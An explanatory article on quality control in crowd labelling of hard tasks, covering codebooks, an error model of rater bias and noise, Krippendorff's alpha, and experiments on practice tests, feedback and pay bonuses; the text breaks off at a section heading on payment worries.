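# Quality control for crowd labelling of hard tasks: practice tests, pay incentives, pooling and rater screening

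## What is crowd labelling, and why do hard tasks go wrong?

Crowd labelling means getting many people without specialist training to label material, for example by judging whether a photograph contains a dog, a comment is abusive or a news story can be trusted. Companies use the labels to moderate websites and to train and test AI models, and social scientists use them as data. The people who label are called raters, and the person or organisation that writes the task and pays for it is called the requester. Requesters usually find raters through an online platform that handles recruitment and payment. For two decades the best known of these platforms was Amazon Mechanical Turk, which closed on 30 September 2026.

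Crowd labelling works well when the answer is obvious. On harder questions, raters make many mistakes and disagree with one another, and requesters have four main ways to respond. They can give raters a practice test, with feedback on known answers, before the paid work starts. They can pay extra for good labels (a performance bonus). They can collect several answers per item and combine them (pooling), or they can be selective about who rates (screening). Which of these is worth the money depends on the kind of mistakes raters make.

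### How a labelling job runs

In this invented example, a requester wants to know whether a comment is toxic and how misleading a headline is. The comment, posted under a news story, is "Typical. Your lot always need everything explained twice." The headline, "Is the council hiding what is in your tap water?", appears above an article reporting that the water passed its routine tests.

The requester starts by writing a codebook, which defines each label and gives examples and borderline cases. It should settle questions such as whether "toxic" covers sneering at a group or only swearing and threats, and whether a headline can mislead if every word in it is defensible. Phrasing also matters, so some requesters test it. *Ex Machina* (2016), a study of personal attacks in Wikipedia discussions, tried several versions of its question and kept the one on which raters agreed most over a set of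 1,000 comments.

Next the requester posts the job. *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?* (Snow, O'Connor and colleagues, 2008) describes how this worked on Mechanical Turk. The requester set a price per form, chose how many different accounts should answer each one, and could restrict the job to raters who had done well on a small test or had a good record of accepted work. Raters chose which jobs to do and how much of each, so a few people often did a large share of the work. Afterwards the requester approved or refused the work and could add a bonus.

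Say five raters see each item. Three call the comment toxic and two do not, so the majority label is "toxic". On a scale from 1 (not misleading at all) to 7 (extremely misleading), the five give the headline 2, 3, 3, 5 and 6, an average of 3.8. If the requester flags headlines at 4 and above, this one is not flagged. Anyone who downloads only the final labels sees "toxic" and "3.8", and cannot tell whether the vote on the comment was three to two or unanimous.

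Many choices made during labelling leave no trace in the published dataset. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 publications on labelling and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on labelling projects. One interviewee's team was labelling trial transcripts for gender stereotypes and could not settle whether an interrupted exchange counted once or three times. They chose larger units of text because raters would then agree more. As a result, a remark repeated three times was recorded as one, though it probably affects a jury more than a remark made once.

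### What makes a task hard

Deciding whether a comment is toxic takes more interpretation than deciding whether a photograph contains a dog. If the codebook doesn't cover sneering at a group, two careful raters can both follow it and give different answers. Harvey and colleagues call this ambiguity and distinguish it from impossibility, where the item lacks the information needed to label it. The sample comment may have both problems. The right label could depend on who "your lot" are, which raters can't tell from the comment alone.

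Judging the headline takes knowledge that most raters lack. Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues (2021) point out in *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments* that an article can mislead without making any factual claim, for instance by asking a question that invites the wrong inference. Checking such an article statement by statement would find nothing false. They also cite earlier research in which journalists assessing articles tended to look for corroboration elsewhere, while college students and even history professors relied more on signals within the article.

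Checking other sources takes time, and the requester usually cannot see whether a rater did it. A rater who looked up the water tests and one who only glanced at the headline can both answer "3". If the requester pays a flat price per item, the rater who only glanced at the headline earns more per hour.

Labellers may also disagree even when they understand the codebook, know the facts and work carefully, because they differ over how much contempt is acceptable in public conversation. It is disputed whether a comment that divides them in this way has one right label.

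Zhang and colleagues (2025), as reported by Harvey and colleagues, found that managers of labelling projects often treat every case of low agreement as rater error and reject the work of large numbers of people without paying them. If the real problem was a vague codebook, the raters lose their wages and the next batch of labels is no better.

### The error model

A simple equation helps to keep these problems apart. Resnick and colleagues proposed it to interpret liberal, conservative and professional ratings of news articles:

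**judgement = truth + group offset + rater noise**

Truth is the correct label for the item, which nobody observes directly. The group offset is the gap between that truth and the average judgement of the whole population the raters come from. Rater noise is how far one person's judgement differs from that average because of individual differences, tiredness or distraction. The offset depends on both the group and the item, so the same raters may be right on average about one headline and far off on the next. It can come from limited expertise or ideological bias, and Resnick and colleagues could not tell the two apart in their own data.

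Averaging reduces the noise in raters' scores but not the offset. If *k* raters judge independently, and one rater's noise has a standard deviation of *s*, the noise in their mean has a standard deviation of *s*/√*k*. Suppose the tap-water headline deserves a 6, the population of raters would average 4, and *s* is 1.5. The offset is then 2 points, and the typical (root-mean-square) error of a single rater is √(2² + 1.5²) = 2.5 points. Averaging nine raters reduces the error to 2.06, and adding ninety-one more reduces it only to 2.01.

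In practice, raters may share only part of their bias. *Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026) gives a formula for this case: *k* judges whose biases correlate at *ρ* remove bias about as well as *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*) independent judges. Twelve judges are therefore equivalent to about 1.1 independent judges at a correlation of 0.9, and to fewer than two at 0.5. Their noise still falls to 0.29 of one judge's, so at 0.9 the panel's verdicts look much steadier but are almost as biased as a single judge's. These figures come from arithmetic, not an experiment, and 0.9 is a value chosen for illustration.

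The four methods act on different terms of the equation:

| Method | Effect on rater noise | Effect on group offset |
|---|---|---|
| Practice test | Falls if raters learn to apply the codebook in the same way | Falls if feedback corrects a shared misreading or lack of skill; grows if the accepted answers are wrong |
| Performance bonus | Falls if carelessness was the cause | Falls only if more effort, such as a search, leads raters to the right answer |
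| Pooling | Falls as raters are added | Stays, unless the pool mixes groups whose offsets point in opposite directions |
| Screening | Falls if it keeps out careless raters | Moves either way, because it changes who the group is |

These are predictions from the model, and experiments are needed to measure the size of the effects. But some failures are foreseeable without experiments. For example, a bonus will not help a rater decide how to label "your lot" if the codebook does not cover the case and the comment gives no context.

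### Accuracy, majority match and Krippendorff's alpha

Accuracy is the share of a rater's labels that match the reference labels. For scores on a scale, researchers often use the correlation with reference scores instead. Experts normally provide the reference labels and scores. A gold item is an item whose accepted label is known. Requesters mix gold items with other items to check raters, or use them to teach raters.

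A gold label is a stand-in for a truth that nobody observes directly, and sometimes it is a poor one. Researchers told Harvey and colleagues that gold items need to represent the whole concept, or they will systematically miss problems. For example, if every gold headline is an outright falsehood, a rater who never notices insinuation can still get a perfect score. Gold labels can also be wrong. When Snow and colleagues asked raters which sense of "president" each of 177 passages used, the pooled answer differed from the gold label for only one passage. Nine of the ten raters had correctly disagreed with the gold label, which classified the Egyptian president as the head of a company.

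Experts are expensive, so requesters often use match with the majority instead, which is the share of a rater's labels that equal the most common answer to the same items. In the error model, this measures the rater's distance from the centre of the group, so it can reveal noise but not an offset that the whole group shares.

Raw agreement between raters has a further weakness. If 95% of comments are harmless, two people who click "not toxic" every time without reading will agree on everything. An agreement coefficient corrects for this by asking how far raters agree beyond chance. A widely used one is Krippendorff's alpha, which Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines as

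**α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ**

where Dₒ is the disagreement observed and Dₑ is the disagreement to expect if chance alone had matched labels to items. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0. The coefficient copes with any number of raters, with missing answers, and with scales as well as categories. For two raters giving yes-or-no labels it reduces to

**α = 1 − (n − 1) × d / (n₀ × n₁)**

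where *d* is the number of items on which the two differ, *n* is the total number of labels, and *n*₀ and *n*₁ count the "no" and "yes" labels. Krippendorff's own example has two raters, Meg and Owen, and ten items. If the items are comments and the two possible labels are "toxic" and "not toxic", the ten comments divide like this:

| | Owen: toxic | Owen: not toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Meg: toxic | 1 comment | 1 comment |
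| Meg: not toxic | 3 comments | 5 comments |

They agree on six comments out of ten, but 14 of the 20 labels are "not toxic", so chance alone would produce a good deal of agreement. Alpha is 1 − (19 × 4) / (14 × 6) = 0.095, barely better than chance.

Real projects show the same gap. In *SQuARe* (2023), a dataset of sensitive questions and acceptable responses, all raters gave the same answer to one of the labelling questions in 98.22% of cases, yet alpha was only 0.13. When nearly every label is the same, the expected disagreement is tiny, so even a few real disagreements can make alpha low. A low alpha on such a task therefore does not prove that most of the labels are bad.

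### How raters can agree and still be wrong

A high alpha proves less than many requesters would like. Imagine 100 headlines, of which 60 are fair, 22 mislead through a false statement, and 18 mislead through insinuation, like the one about tap water. Three raters check statements and never think about insinuation. Through inattention each also overlooks two of the 22 false statements, a different two in each case. The yardsticks then come out as follows:

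| Yardstick | Result |
|---|---|
| Agreement between any two raters | 96% |
| Each rater's match with the majority | 98% |
| Krippendorff's alpha for any two raters | 0.88 |
| Each rater's accuracy | 80% |
| Accuracy of the majority label | 82% |
| Misleading headlines that the majority label catches | 22 of 40 |

Pooling removed the random errors caused by inattention, but the majority still mislabelled the 18 insinuating headlines. A fourth rater who read every article properly and identified all 40 would match the majority on only 82 of the 100 headlines. That would be by far the lowest match rate of the four, so a requester who screened raters on majority match would drop her first.

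Requesters do screen raters by their agreement with the majority. *Ranking Entities in the Age of Two Webs* (2015), which had raters judge the relevance and correctness of facts, reports an alpha of 0.22 and describes it as unsatisfactory. Removing raters who disagreed with the majority in more than 41.2% of cases raised alpha to 0.46. Many of those raters were probably careless, but removing them would have raised alpha even if they were right, so the increase is not evidence that the remaining labels were more accurate. Most of the managers Harvey and colleagues interviewed tried to reach high agreement because they felt they needed it for outsiders to accept their data, though they acknowledged that agreement does not imply correctness.

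### From cheap labels to the end of Mechanical Turk

Amazon launched Mechanical Turk in 2005, and experiments by Snow and colleagues in 2008 gave researchers an early reason to trust it. The team chose five language tasks that already had expert labels: rating emotions in headlines, scoring the similarity of word pairs, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, putting events in order, and identifying which sense of the word "president" a sentence uses. They collected ten answers per item, buying 21,690 labels for $25.82.

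A single non-expert was usually worse than a single expert, but averages of several non-experts did much better. Across the emotion ratings, the mean of four non-experts agreed with the experts about as well as one expert did, though two were enough for anger and even ten were too few for fear. When non-experts judged whether one sentence follows from another, the majority vote of ten was 89.7% accurate. Experts had agreed with each other on 91% and 96% of different parts of the same collection.

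Snow and colleagues also used gold items to weight the votes. They gave more weight to raters who had better separated true from false cases on those items, no weight to raters who clicked at random, and negative weight to raters who were reliably wrong. This raised accuracy by an average of 4.0% on sentence inference and 3.4% on event order.

These are impressive results for the price, but Snow and colleagues chose tasks they thought non-experts would find natural and could learn, and allowed only multiple-choice or numerical answers. Most of the error was apparently the kind that averages out. We can't assume that four non-experts would equal one expert on the tap-water headline, where raters may all lack the same piece of knowledge.

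Mechanical Turk grew from more than 100,000 registered raters in 2007 to more than 500,000 in 2011, though only a small fraction were active at any time. It then declined. An organiser of its workers described years of low investment by Amazon while raters moved to competitors, according to The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026). Scale AI, Mercor and Prolific now recruit people for similar work. Amazon announced the closure in August 2026, citing only an internal assessment. Mechanical Turk's raters are also no longer available through two other Amazon labelling services, and transaction records will stay accessible only until 28 January 2027, according to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Mechanical Turk is no longer available* (2026).

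Most of the experiments on quality control date from 2009 to 2021 and used this platform, so nobody can now repeat them with the same pool of raters. The arithmetic of averaging applies to any pool, but the effect of a bonus or a practice test is less likely to carry over, because it depends on how much raters were earning, how experienced they were and how many were careless to begin with.

The date of an experiment matters as well as the platform. The Next Web cites a 2023 study by researchers in Switzerland which found that up to 46% of Mechanical Turk's raters were using AI models to complete their tasks. Results from the platform's last years may therefore partly reflect the work of chatbots, which raters did not have in 2012. The newer firms sell curated workforces and expert labelling, so a screening test that removed many careless raters from an open marketplace may remove few from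 theirs.

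## Do practice tests make raters more accurate?

A requester can use a practice test to explain the right answers to raters, to turn away those who miss a pass mark, or both. Explanations may teach raters to label better, while a pass mark only changes who does the work. If most of the available raters misread the codebook in the same way, turning people away shrinks the workforce without correcting the misreading, and only teaching can help.

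### Teaching or selecting?

Suppose half the raters on a platform label 80% of items correctly and the other half 60%. Excluding exactly the weaker half with a pass mark would raise average accuracy from 70% to 80% without any rater improving.

Following the same raters over time doesn't solve the problem if the requester counts only those who passed. Suppose every rater has a 70% chance of getting any item right, and practice has no effect. They label ten items, then take a ten-item test with a pass mark of eight. About 38% pass, purely by luck. Those who pass average 8.5 on the test, compared with 7 on the first ten items, so practice seems to have helped them a lot, but they will average 7 again on the next ten.

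In real projects, the effects of training and screening are often mixed. *HeQ* (2025), a Hebrew reading-comprehension dataset, gave raters on Prolific personal feedback on the questions they wrote, then invited those who improved to do more and disqualified those who did not. It reports that most raters' questions improved significantly after several rounds. Some raters probably did learn, but only those who improved could stay, so the ones who stayed would tend to show improvement even if the feedback was useless.

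A requester who only wants good labels may not care whether practice tests improve raters or screen out weak ones. *Cross-domain-aware Worker Selection with Training for Crowdsourced Annotation* (2024) describes a method that does both, in separate steps. In each round, raters answer questions and check the answers. The requester then updates an estimate of each rater's ability and keeps the best half for the next round, so raters are selected for their ability after practice.

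Liu, Soderland and colleagues (2016), in *Effective Crowd Annotation for Relation Extraction*, got a large improvement from a combination they call gated instruction. Their Mechanical Turk raters read sentences that mentioned a person and a place, and marked whether each sentence gave the person's nationality or identified the place as where they were born, lived or died. The official guidelines count only what the sentence states, so if it reports that someone works in a city, marking the city as their home is an error, even if they probably live there.

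Raters began with a tutorial that explained each mistake and made them correct it before they could continue. They then answered five gold questions, still with feedback, and those who got most of them wrong had to leave. The paid work included hidden gold questions, which were frequent at first and then increasingly rare. Anyone who scored below 80% on the last ten had to stop.

Liu and colleagues compared their labels with ones that Angeli and colleagues had bought for the same sentences in 2014. In a sample of 200, precision (the share of marked relations that were correct) was 0.77 with gated instruction and 0.50 without it. Recall (the share of true relations that raters marked) was 0.78 with it and 0.70 without. An AI model that extracts such relations from text also did better with the new labels. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.40 with no crowd labels, 0.43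 with the older ones and 0.47 with the new ones.

This comparison can't show how much each part of gated instruction, including the teaching, contributed to the difference. Angeli and colleagues had also used gold questions to exclude poor raters, so the mere presence of screening can't explain it. But gated instruction screened more strictly, and it also added a tutorial, feedback, a bonus for finishing ten batches and a purpose-built website. Raters were not randomly assigned to the two versions, and two of the researchers themselves judged which labels in the sample were right. The package as a whole seems to work well for a task with settled written rules. An experiment by Mitra and colleagues (2015) also can't separate the effects of teaching and screening where it followed worked examples with a qualification test.

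### A randomised test on civility

In *Better Crowdcoding*, Budak, Garrett and Sude (2021) isolated the effect of teaching by assigning raters at random and letting everyone continue, however badly they did in practice. The raters judged whether each of 30 posts from social media and news sites was civil or uncivil. Everyone saw a short description of both labels, which defined an uncivil post as one that insults people or their ideas, argues that those who disagree should suffer, or tells them to stop expressing opinions. Four trained students and one of the researchers had already labelled 15 of the posts civil and 15 uncivil, settling disagreements by discussion.

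The experiment used a 2×2 design in which raters received a codebook, practice posts, both or neither. The codebook was 572 words long, and a summary of it appeared above each post. After each of the seven practice posts, raters learned whether they had been right and read a detailed justification of the correct label. The researchers ran the experiment with 217 students at Ohio State University and again with 677 Mechanical Turk raters, who earned $2.50 for about 15 minutes' work.

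Among the Turk raters, accuracy was 0.67 with neither aid and 0.73 with both, or about two more posts rated correctly out of 30. The table compares the groups by odds ratio, where the odds are the number of right answers for each wrong one. Raters with neither aid had odds of about two, and an odds ratio of 1.37 means the odds were 1.37 times as high.

| Aid given to Turk raters | Odds ratio for a correct label | Krippendorff's alpha |
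|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 0.36 |
| Codebook | 1.18 | 0.38 |
| Practice | 1.33 | 0.38 |
| Both | 1.37 | 0.38 |

Practice helped raters more than the codebook, and giving them both was only slightly better than practice alone. Among the students, overall accuracy did not differ significantly between groups, and alpha ranged from 0.21 to 0.25.

Nobody had to pass the practice test, so the gain among Turk raters seems to come from teaching rather than screening. Dropout could also explain the gain if practice drove away the least committed, since 106 of the 783 people who agreed to take part did not finish. But the practice-only group does not seem to have lost more people than the other groups, as its 167 raters made up almost exactly a quarter of all who finished.

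### Why did raters get worse at civil posts?

In both experiments, raters who had either aid called more posts uncivil. They therefore caught more of the uncivil posts but mislabelled more of the civil ones, which the average doesn't show. Compared with the group without aids, students who only practised had odds of a correct label that were a third higher on uncivil posts (an odds ratio of 1.33) and more than a third lower on civil posts (0.63).

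Practice seems to have moved the error model's group offset more than it reduced rater noise, which would explain why alpha barely changed. Raters became more willing to answer "uncivil", but they disagreed about as much as before over which posts were uncivil.

Whether such a shift is an improvement depends on how common uncivil posts are. Suppose, using invented figures, that practice raises accuracy on uncivil posts from 60% to 75% and lowers it on civil posts from 80% to 75%. If half the posts are uncivil, as in the experiment, overall accuracy rises from 70% to 75%. If only one post in ten is uncivil, it falls from 78% to 75%. A requester who tried out the practice test on a balanced set would therefore see accuracy improve, but would get worse labels on a real job where uncivil posts are that rare.

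The practice set may have caused the shift, since five of its seven posts were uncivil. Raters could have inferred that most later posts would also be uncivil, or they may have had more practice in recognising uncivil posts than civil ones. Budak and colleagues did not test this hypothesis by varying the mix, but they warn that a different mix could change the results. An earlier experiment lends the hypothesis some support. Le, Edmonds and colleagues, in *Ensuring quality in crowdsourced search relevance evaluation*, varied the training questions given to people judging search results and found that accuracy was best when the questions were spread evenly across the possible labels.

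But the mix can't be the whole explanation, because the codebook produced a similar shift in raters who saw no practice posts. Perhaps any detailed account of incivility makes people notice more of it. An experiment with two uncivil practice posts and five civil ones would help to decide, because the shift should shrink or reverse if the mix causes it.

### Is practice worth the cost?

Requesters must pay for practice time, and they could spend the same money on more raters per post. Budak and colleagues used their data to simulate this trade-off. For each of the 30 posts, they drew raters at random from one of the experimental groups, took the majority label and checked it against the accepted one. They tried every odd number of raters from 1 to 31 and ran each simulation 1,000 times. They calculated the cost from all the time raters spent on instruction and labelling, at $15 an hour.

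With practice alone, the majority of three Turk raters per post was right 77% of the time, while no number of Turk raters reached 75% without practice. If all raters did similar amounts of work, the practice version took 9,368 seconds and cost about $39 for 30 posts. If a few raters did most of the work, as usually happens on such platforms, fewer people had to practise and the cost was about $25. Adding the codebook to practice raised the cost from about $39 to about $60 and left accuracy much the same.

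Among Turk raters who had neither aid, adding raters beyond five per post made the majority label less accurate, until the largest groups did no better than a single rater. This can happen when most raters are wrong about a post, because a larger group is less likely to reach a correct majority by luck. Budak and colleagues speculate that Turk raters had picked up the same labelling habits from earlier jobs. After practice, adding raters improved accuracy. If they are right, practice corrected some of the shared errors that prevent pooling from working.

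The best strategy depended on how much the requester would pay for each percentage point of accuracy over the whole job. The best choice was no instruction at $1 a point, and practice with 25 raters per post at $50. Practice without the codebook was best at the vast majority of prices, and there was no price at which buying the codebook was best.

These calculations assume an even split between civil and uncivil posts, so they don't establish that practice is worth its cost on an ordinary comment section. They also undervalue practice, because they are based on a job of only 30 posts. *Activating the Annotator* (2026), a paper about having raters write down relevant experiences before they label, notes that qualification tests are expensive per rater but cost almost nothing per label in batches of realistic size.

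### Practising or reading an expert's solution

Raters can judge a post in a few seconds, but some tasks, such as the tap-water headline, require research. It is less clear that practice is the best training for those tasks. Doroudi, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Toward a Learning Science for Complex Crowdsourcing Tasks*, gave Mechanical Turk raters questions that typically took several web searches to answer. Raters received either no training or one of four kinds of training, each consisting of two tasks, and then answered five test questions.

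| Training | Accuracy per test question | Share of starters who finished | Pay for training, per rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.48 | 38% | $0 |
| Answer two extra questions | 0.54 | 19% | $2.43 |
| Answer two questions, then see an expert's solution to each | 0.51 | 19% | $2.44 |
| Read two expert solutions | 0.61 | 39% | $0.20 |
| Check two other raters' solutions | 0.55 | 29% | $1.00 |

Of the four forms of training, reading expert solutions was the cheapest and had the best results. Only reading expert solutions and checking other raters' work led to a statistically significant improvement in accuracy per question over no training. The usual practice test, in which raters try an item and then see the answer, had the lowest accuracy of the four.

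The wrong answers suggest why. Many raters solved the first part of a question and submitted that intermediate result as their final answer. This mistake was possible on four test questions, where it made up 16–31% of the wrong answers from raters who had practised and then seen a solution, compared with 31–61% from raters with no training. Those who had practised had learned to avoid the mistake, but on the one question where it wasn't possible, they were right only 26% of the time, compared with 43% for raters with no training. Doroudi and colleagues suggest that raters looked at the expert's solution only to find out where they had gone wrong, and so did not learn new ways to search. Those who had answered the practice questions correctly may also have made less effort because they thought they were doing well enough.

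Differences in drop-out rates make the training methods harder to compare. Raters who completed two long practice questions were probably more patient than average, so their accuracy of 0.51 may overstate the benefit of that training. As many raters stayed when they read expert solutions as when they had no training, so the advantage of reading solutions is unlikely to have come from selection.

A requester may not know how to solve the task, and so may be unable to write expert solutions. Data from Doroudi and colleagues' first experiment suggested that long solutions taught people more, whether or not the answer was correct. In a second experiment, they had raters check a short solution by another rater and then one of at least 800 characters. These raters' accuracy was 0.59, the same as for raters who read expert solutions in that experiment. The 34 raters who got a medium-length solution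 followed by a very long one reached 0.69, but the researchers picked out this group afterwards, so the result needs to be tested in a new experiment.

Practice with answers worked on civility but did little for web search. One likely reason is that a civility rater mainly needs to know what the requester counts as uncivil, and a short correction can convey that. By contrast, a person who lacks a method for finding the answer to a search task needs to be shown a method and read it with some care.

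### Feedback during the work

The benefit of practice before the job can also fade. Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues studied this on Mechanical Turk in 2021, in *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help*. Raters had to draw a box around every face in photographs containing one to 14 faces. The score for each face was the overlap between the rater's box and the correct box, as a percentage of the total area the two boxes covered. A missed face scored zero. Scores fell as the number of faces grew.

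The researchers tried five remedies: setting the pay by the number of faces, paying a bonus afterwards for each face, splitting the photographs into smaller jobs, having raters build on one another's work, and using "visible gold". With visible gold, about one photograph in five was a gold item, and raters saw their errors on it as soon as they submitted it. Only visible gold improved on the ordinary version of the task, raising the average score from 73.7 to 75.5. The scores for the other four remedies ranged from 55.6 to 71.7.

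The gain of 1.8 points is small, and the evidence for it is weaker than the reported significance tests suggest. Only 24 raters did the ordinary version, and the tests treated each submission as independent, although submissions by the same person tend to be similar.

The timing results are more useful. Giving all the visible gold at the start produced the same average of 75.5, but quality declined as raters went on, whereas it held steady when gold items kept appearing. The best design used many gold items at first and fewer later, displayed a running score, paid bonuses for accuracy and blocked raters who kept failing. It scored 79.3, but it combined teaching with incentives and screening. Even in the simpler versions, many raters left after a few photographs once they encountered quality checks. Hettiachchi and colleagues welcome this, but some of the improvement may have come from which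 raters stayed.

Gold items provide feedback only where somebody already knows the answer, while an AI model can comment on any item but may be wrong. In *LabelAId*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested AI feedback on Project Sidewalk, whose volunteers look through street-level images and mark kerb ramps, obstacles and other features that matter to people with mobility disabilities. The model used clues such as the distance to the nearest junction and whether the rater had zoomed in to estimate whether a label was wrong. If it flagged a label, a pop-up offered a tip, for example that driveways are not kerb ramps. The rater could then keep the label, delete it or look at common mistakes.

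Thirty-four newcomers took part, and half of them had the pop-ups. Precision was 19.2% higher in that group, which placed 1,318 correct labels and 165 wrong ones, compared with 1,347 correct and 744 wrong in the other group. Raters with the pop-ups therefore marked almost as many real features and made far fewer false reports. Kerb ramps accounted for four-fifths of the difference in wrong labels.

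The pop-ups probably didn't teach raters much more about accessibility. Both groups took a quiz before and after, and improved by almost the same amount (1.31 points with pop-ups and 1.35 without). Eight of the 17 raters who saw the pop-ups felt that an AI was observing them, so they may just have taken more care. The pop-ups appeared only 172 times, but the groups differed by 579 wrong labels. Either each pop-up prevented several later mistakes, or the groups differed in some other way, which is quite possible with 17 people in each.

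The model's warnings were right 88% of the time for kerb ramps but less than 40% of the time for obstacles and surface problems. Raters overruled most warnings of those two kinds. Li and colleagues think it helped that people had committed to a label before the AI commented on it. A later experiment, *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), gave 410 raters an AI's suggested labels to review on subjective tasks. The raters readily adopted the suggestions, which moved the labels towards the AI's, and they worked no faster.

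### Where practice fails

Practice can't make raters more accurate if they leave before the real work starts. Doroudi and colleagues tested a version in which raters answered a practice question and then saw the solution, and 230 of the 372 people who started it left before finishing the first question. Many raters also left when there was no training, since the test questions were hard too, but a long practice task makes people face that difficulty before they have produced any usable labels.

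Practice items can also differ from the real work. *MENLO* (2025), a project that rates how native-like AI responses sound in 47 languages, gave raters practice tests with a pass mark of 80% and retrained those who scored lower. The expert raters' tests used English examples. Such a test can check whether raters understand the guidelines, but not whether they can apply them to tone or fluency in another language.

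The hardest case is a disputed answer key. If the requester's gold label for the "your lot" comment is "toxic", feedback will teach raters to call such sneers toxic, whether or not that label is right. Something like this may have happened on a small scale in the civility experiment. When the team that prepared the answer key disagreed about a post, it was somewhat more likely to settle on "uncivil" after discussion. Raters who became more willing to say "uncivil" would have gained accuracy on those posts. But some of the disputes were factual, such as when one person didn't recognise a slang term, and discussion is a reasonable way to resolve those.

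Hettiachchi and colleagues left out ambiguous faces, such as those of statues and cartoon characters, so their results don't show how visible gold performs when the answer key is open to dispute. They do point out that visible gold has an advantage over hidden gold because raters can see the supposed answer and object to it, and they recommend giving raters a way to flag faulty items.

Marking raters against a single answer key treats differences of opinion as errors, which is a problem if the requester wants to record those differences. *Activating the Annotator* makes this criticism of quality checks based on agreement, and proposes looking at the quality of raters' reasons instead. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) used a similar approach to collect people's preferences between AI responses. Every rater completed ten training tasks, which included attention tests,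 and had to explain their choices in detail. A group of raters could move on to the main work only if at least 85% of its written explanations were of medium or high quality. The project removed more than 350 people who failed several checks, but preferring the "wrong" response was not a reason for removal.

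## Does paying more, or paying for accuracy, improve the labels?

Raters who understand the codebook may still skim the article and guess, because a careful label usually earns no more than a careless one. A requester can pay more for every label or offer a performance bonus only for good ones. These two approaches work differently, so experiments on "pay" can seem to conflict when some tested higher pay and others tested bonuses.

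Pay could change who takes the job, how many items they label, or how hard they try on each one. Most of the experiments below try to isolate effort. Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015) point out in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* that if researchers posted the same job at two prices, most raters would choose the higher one. The researchers would then be comparing two different crowds, so they instead assign raters to a pay level at random, often after the raters have accepted the job. Such experiments reveal little about whether a better-paid job attracts better raters.

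### More pay, more work

In 2009 Mason and Watts published an experiment in which people put jumbled pictures from traffic cameras in order. The cameras took a picture every two seconds, so the order was hard to work out when traffic was slow, according to The Penn Gazette's *The “Dark Matter” of Social Interaction*, a report of a talk by Watts. The experiment had three levels of pay, and people on higher pay did more work but were no more accurate.

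Yin, Chen and Sun (2013), in *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets*, describe the extra money as a fixed reward for each task completed, whereas the Penn Gazette describes it as a bonus for accuracy. A fixed reward would make the result less surprising, because a rater who is paid as much for a poor answer as for a good one earns the most by submitting the first passable answer and starting another task.

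Mason and Watts had a different explanation, based on anchoring, the tendency to rely heavily on the first figure one sees. In a survey after the task, raters named a fair price that was higher than what they had received, and those who had received more named higher prices. Raters on the top rate therefore felt no better paid than the others and had no more reason to try hard. The form of payment did matter, since raters who had to meet a quota did better work for less money than raters on an equivalent piece rate.

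In a field experiment by Fest, paying by the piece strongly increased the quantity of work without lowering its quality, even though workers could have rushed. As with Mason and Watts, the size of the payment made little difference to quality. In Fest's experiment, high and low piece rates also led to the same quantity of work.

### Raising and cutting a bonus

Yin and colleagues tested whether the size of a performance bonus matters. Their Mechanical Turk raters did two short tasks in a row. Some clicked on alternating buttons for three minutes, and others looked for five differences between two pictures. Each task paid one cent, plus a bonus of 4, 8, 16 or 32 cents for making more than 400 correct clicks or finding all five differences. When both tasks carried the same bonus, raters offered 32 cents did no better than raters offered 4, and those looking for differences spent no more time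 on the task.

Changing the bonus between the two tasks did have an effect. Yin and colleagues measured how much each rater's performance changed from the first task to the second, and compared this with the change among raters who were on 4 cents throughout:

| Bonus for first and second task | Clicks, relative to a constant 4 cents | Differences found, relative to a constant 4 cents |
|---|---|---|
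| 4 cents, then 32 cents | 49 more | 0.30 more |
| 32 cents, then 4 cents | 36 fewer | 0.62 fewer |

The raters in the bottom row earned 4 cents for their second task, the same as the comparison group, but this apparently seemed low to them after they had earned 32 cents for the first.

These effects may be smaller in practice, because Yin and colleagues discarded the data of about a fifth of raters, who could not say afterwards whether the bonus had gone up, gone down or stayed the same. People who overlook a change are unlikely to respond to it. With only two tasks, the study also can't show how long the benefit of a raise lasts, and no requester can keep raising the bonus. A safer lesson is to avoid cutting a bonus partway through a job.

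Everyone in this experiment could earn a bonus of some size, so it doesn't show whether having a bonus is better than having none.

### Two tasks where bonuses helped and two where they did not

Ho and colleagues compared bonuses with no bonus in experiments on Mechanical Turk with raters in the United States. The base payment was 50 cents, and the bonus for reaching a set standard was usually $1. The researchers also checked whether raters who spent longer on a task did it better.

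| Task | Standard for the bonus | Effect of the bonus | Did slower raters do better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find 20 typos in an article | 75% of the typos that other raters found | 1.3 more typos found | Yes, by 0.42 typos a minute |
| Decide whether the pictures in each of 20 pairs are identical | 80% correct | More correct answers than with any fixed payment | Yes, by 0.17 answers a minute |
| Transcribe handwriting | 90% of the words correct | No significant effect | No |
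| Transcribe speech in heavy accents | 80%, 85% or 90% of the words correct | No significant effect | No |

Raters transcribing handwriting already got 95.2% of the words right without a bonus, so there was little left to improve. Raters transcribing speech had more room to improve, with only 75.4% accuracy without a bonus, but they seem to have reached the limit of their ability. For more than four-fifths of the words, the share of raters who got the word right differed by no more than five percentage points with and without a bonus.

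Ho and colleagues conclude that bonuses work only on "effort-responsive" tasks, where trying harder leads to better answers. They suggest that requesters run a small pilot at a fixed price and plot the time each rater takes against the quality of their work. If slower raters do no better, a bonus is probably a waste of money.

This check is cheap, but it can mislead. Some raters are slow because they are careful and others because they are struggling. Mixing the two could hide the benefit of effort and lead the requester to wrongly rule out a bonus. The evidence also covers only four tasks, and Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this part of it is a correlation.

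The four tasks require little interpretation, but by the same principle a bonus might help with the tap-water headline, because raters who make the effort to search can find the water test results. A bonus is unlikely to help with the "your lot" comment, because raters don't have the context they need to judge it.

The bonus also has to reward the right kind of effort. Drawing boxes around faces takes care, but Hettiachchi and colleagues got no improvement from adjusting pay to the number of faces in a photograph, possibly because this compensates raters for a longer task but doesn't pay them more for accurate boxes.

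### Raters already worry about not getting paid

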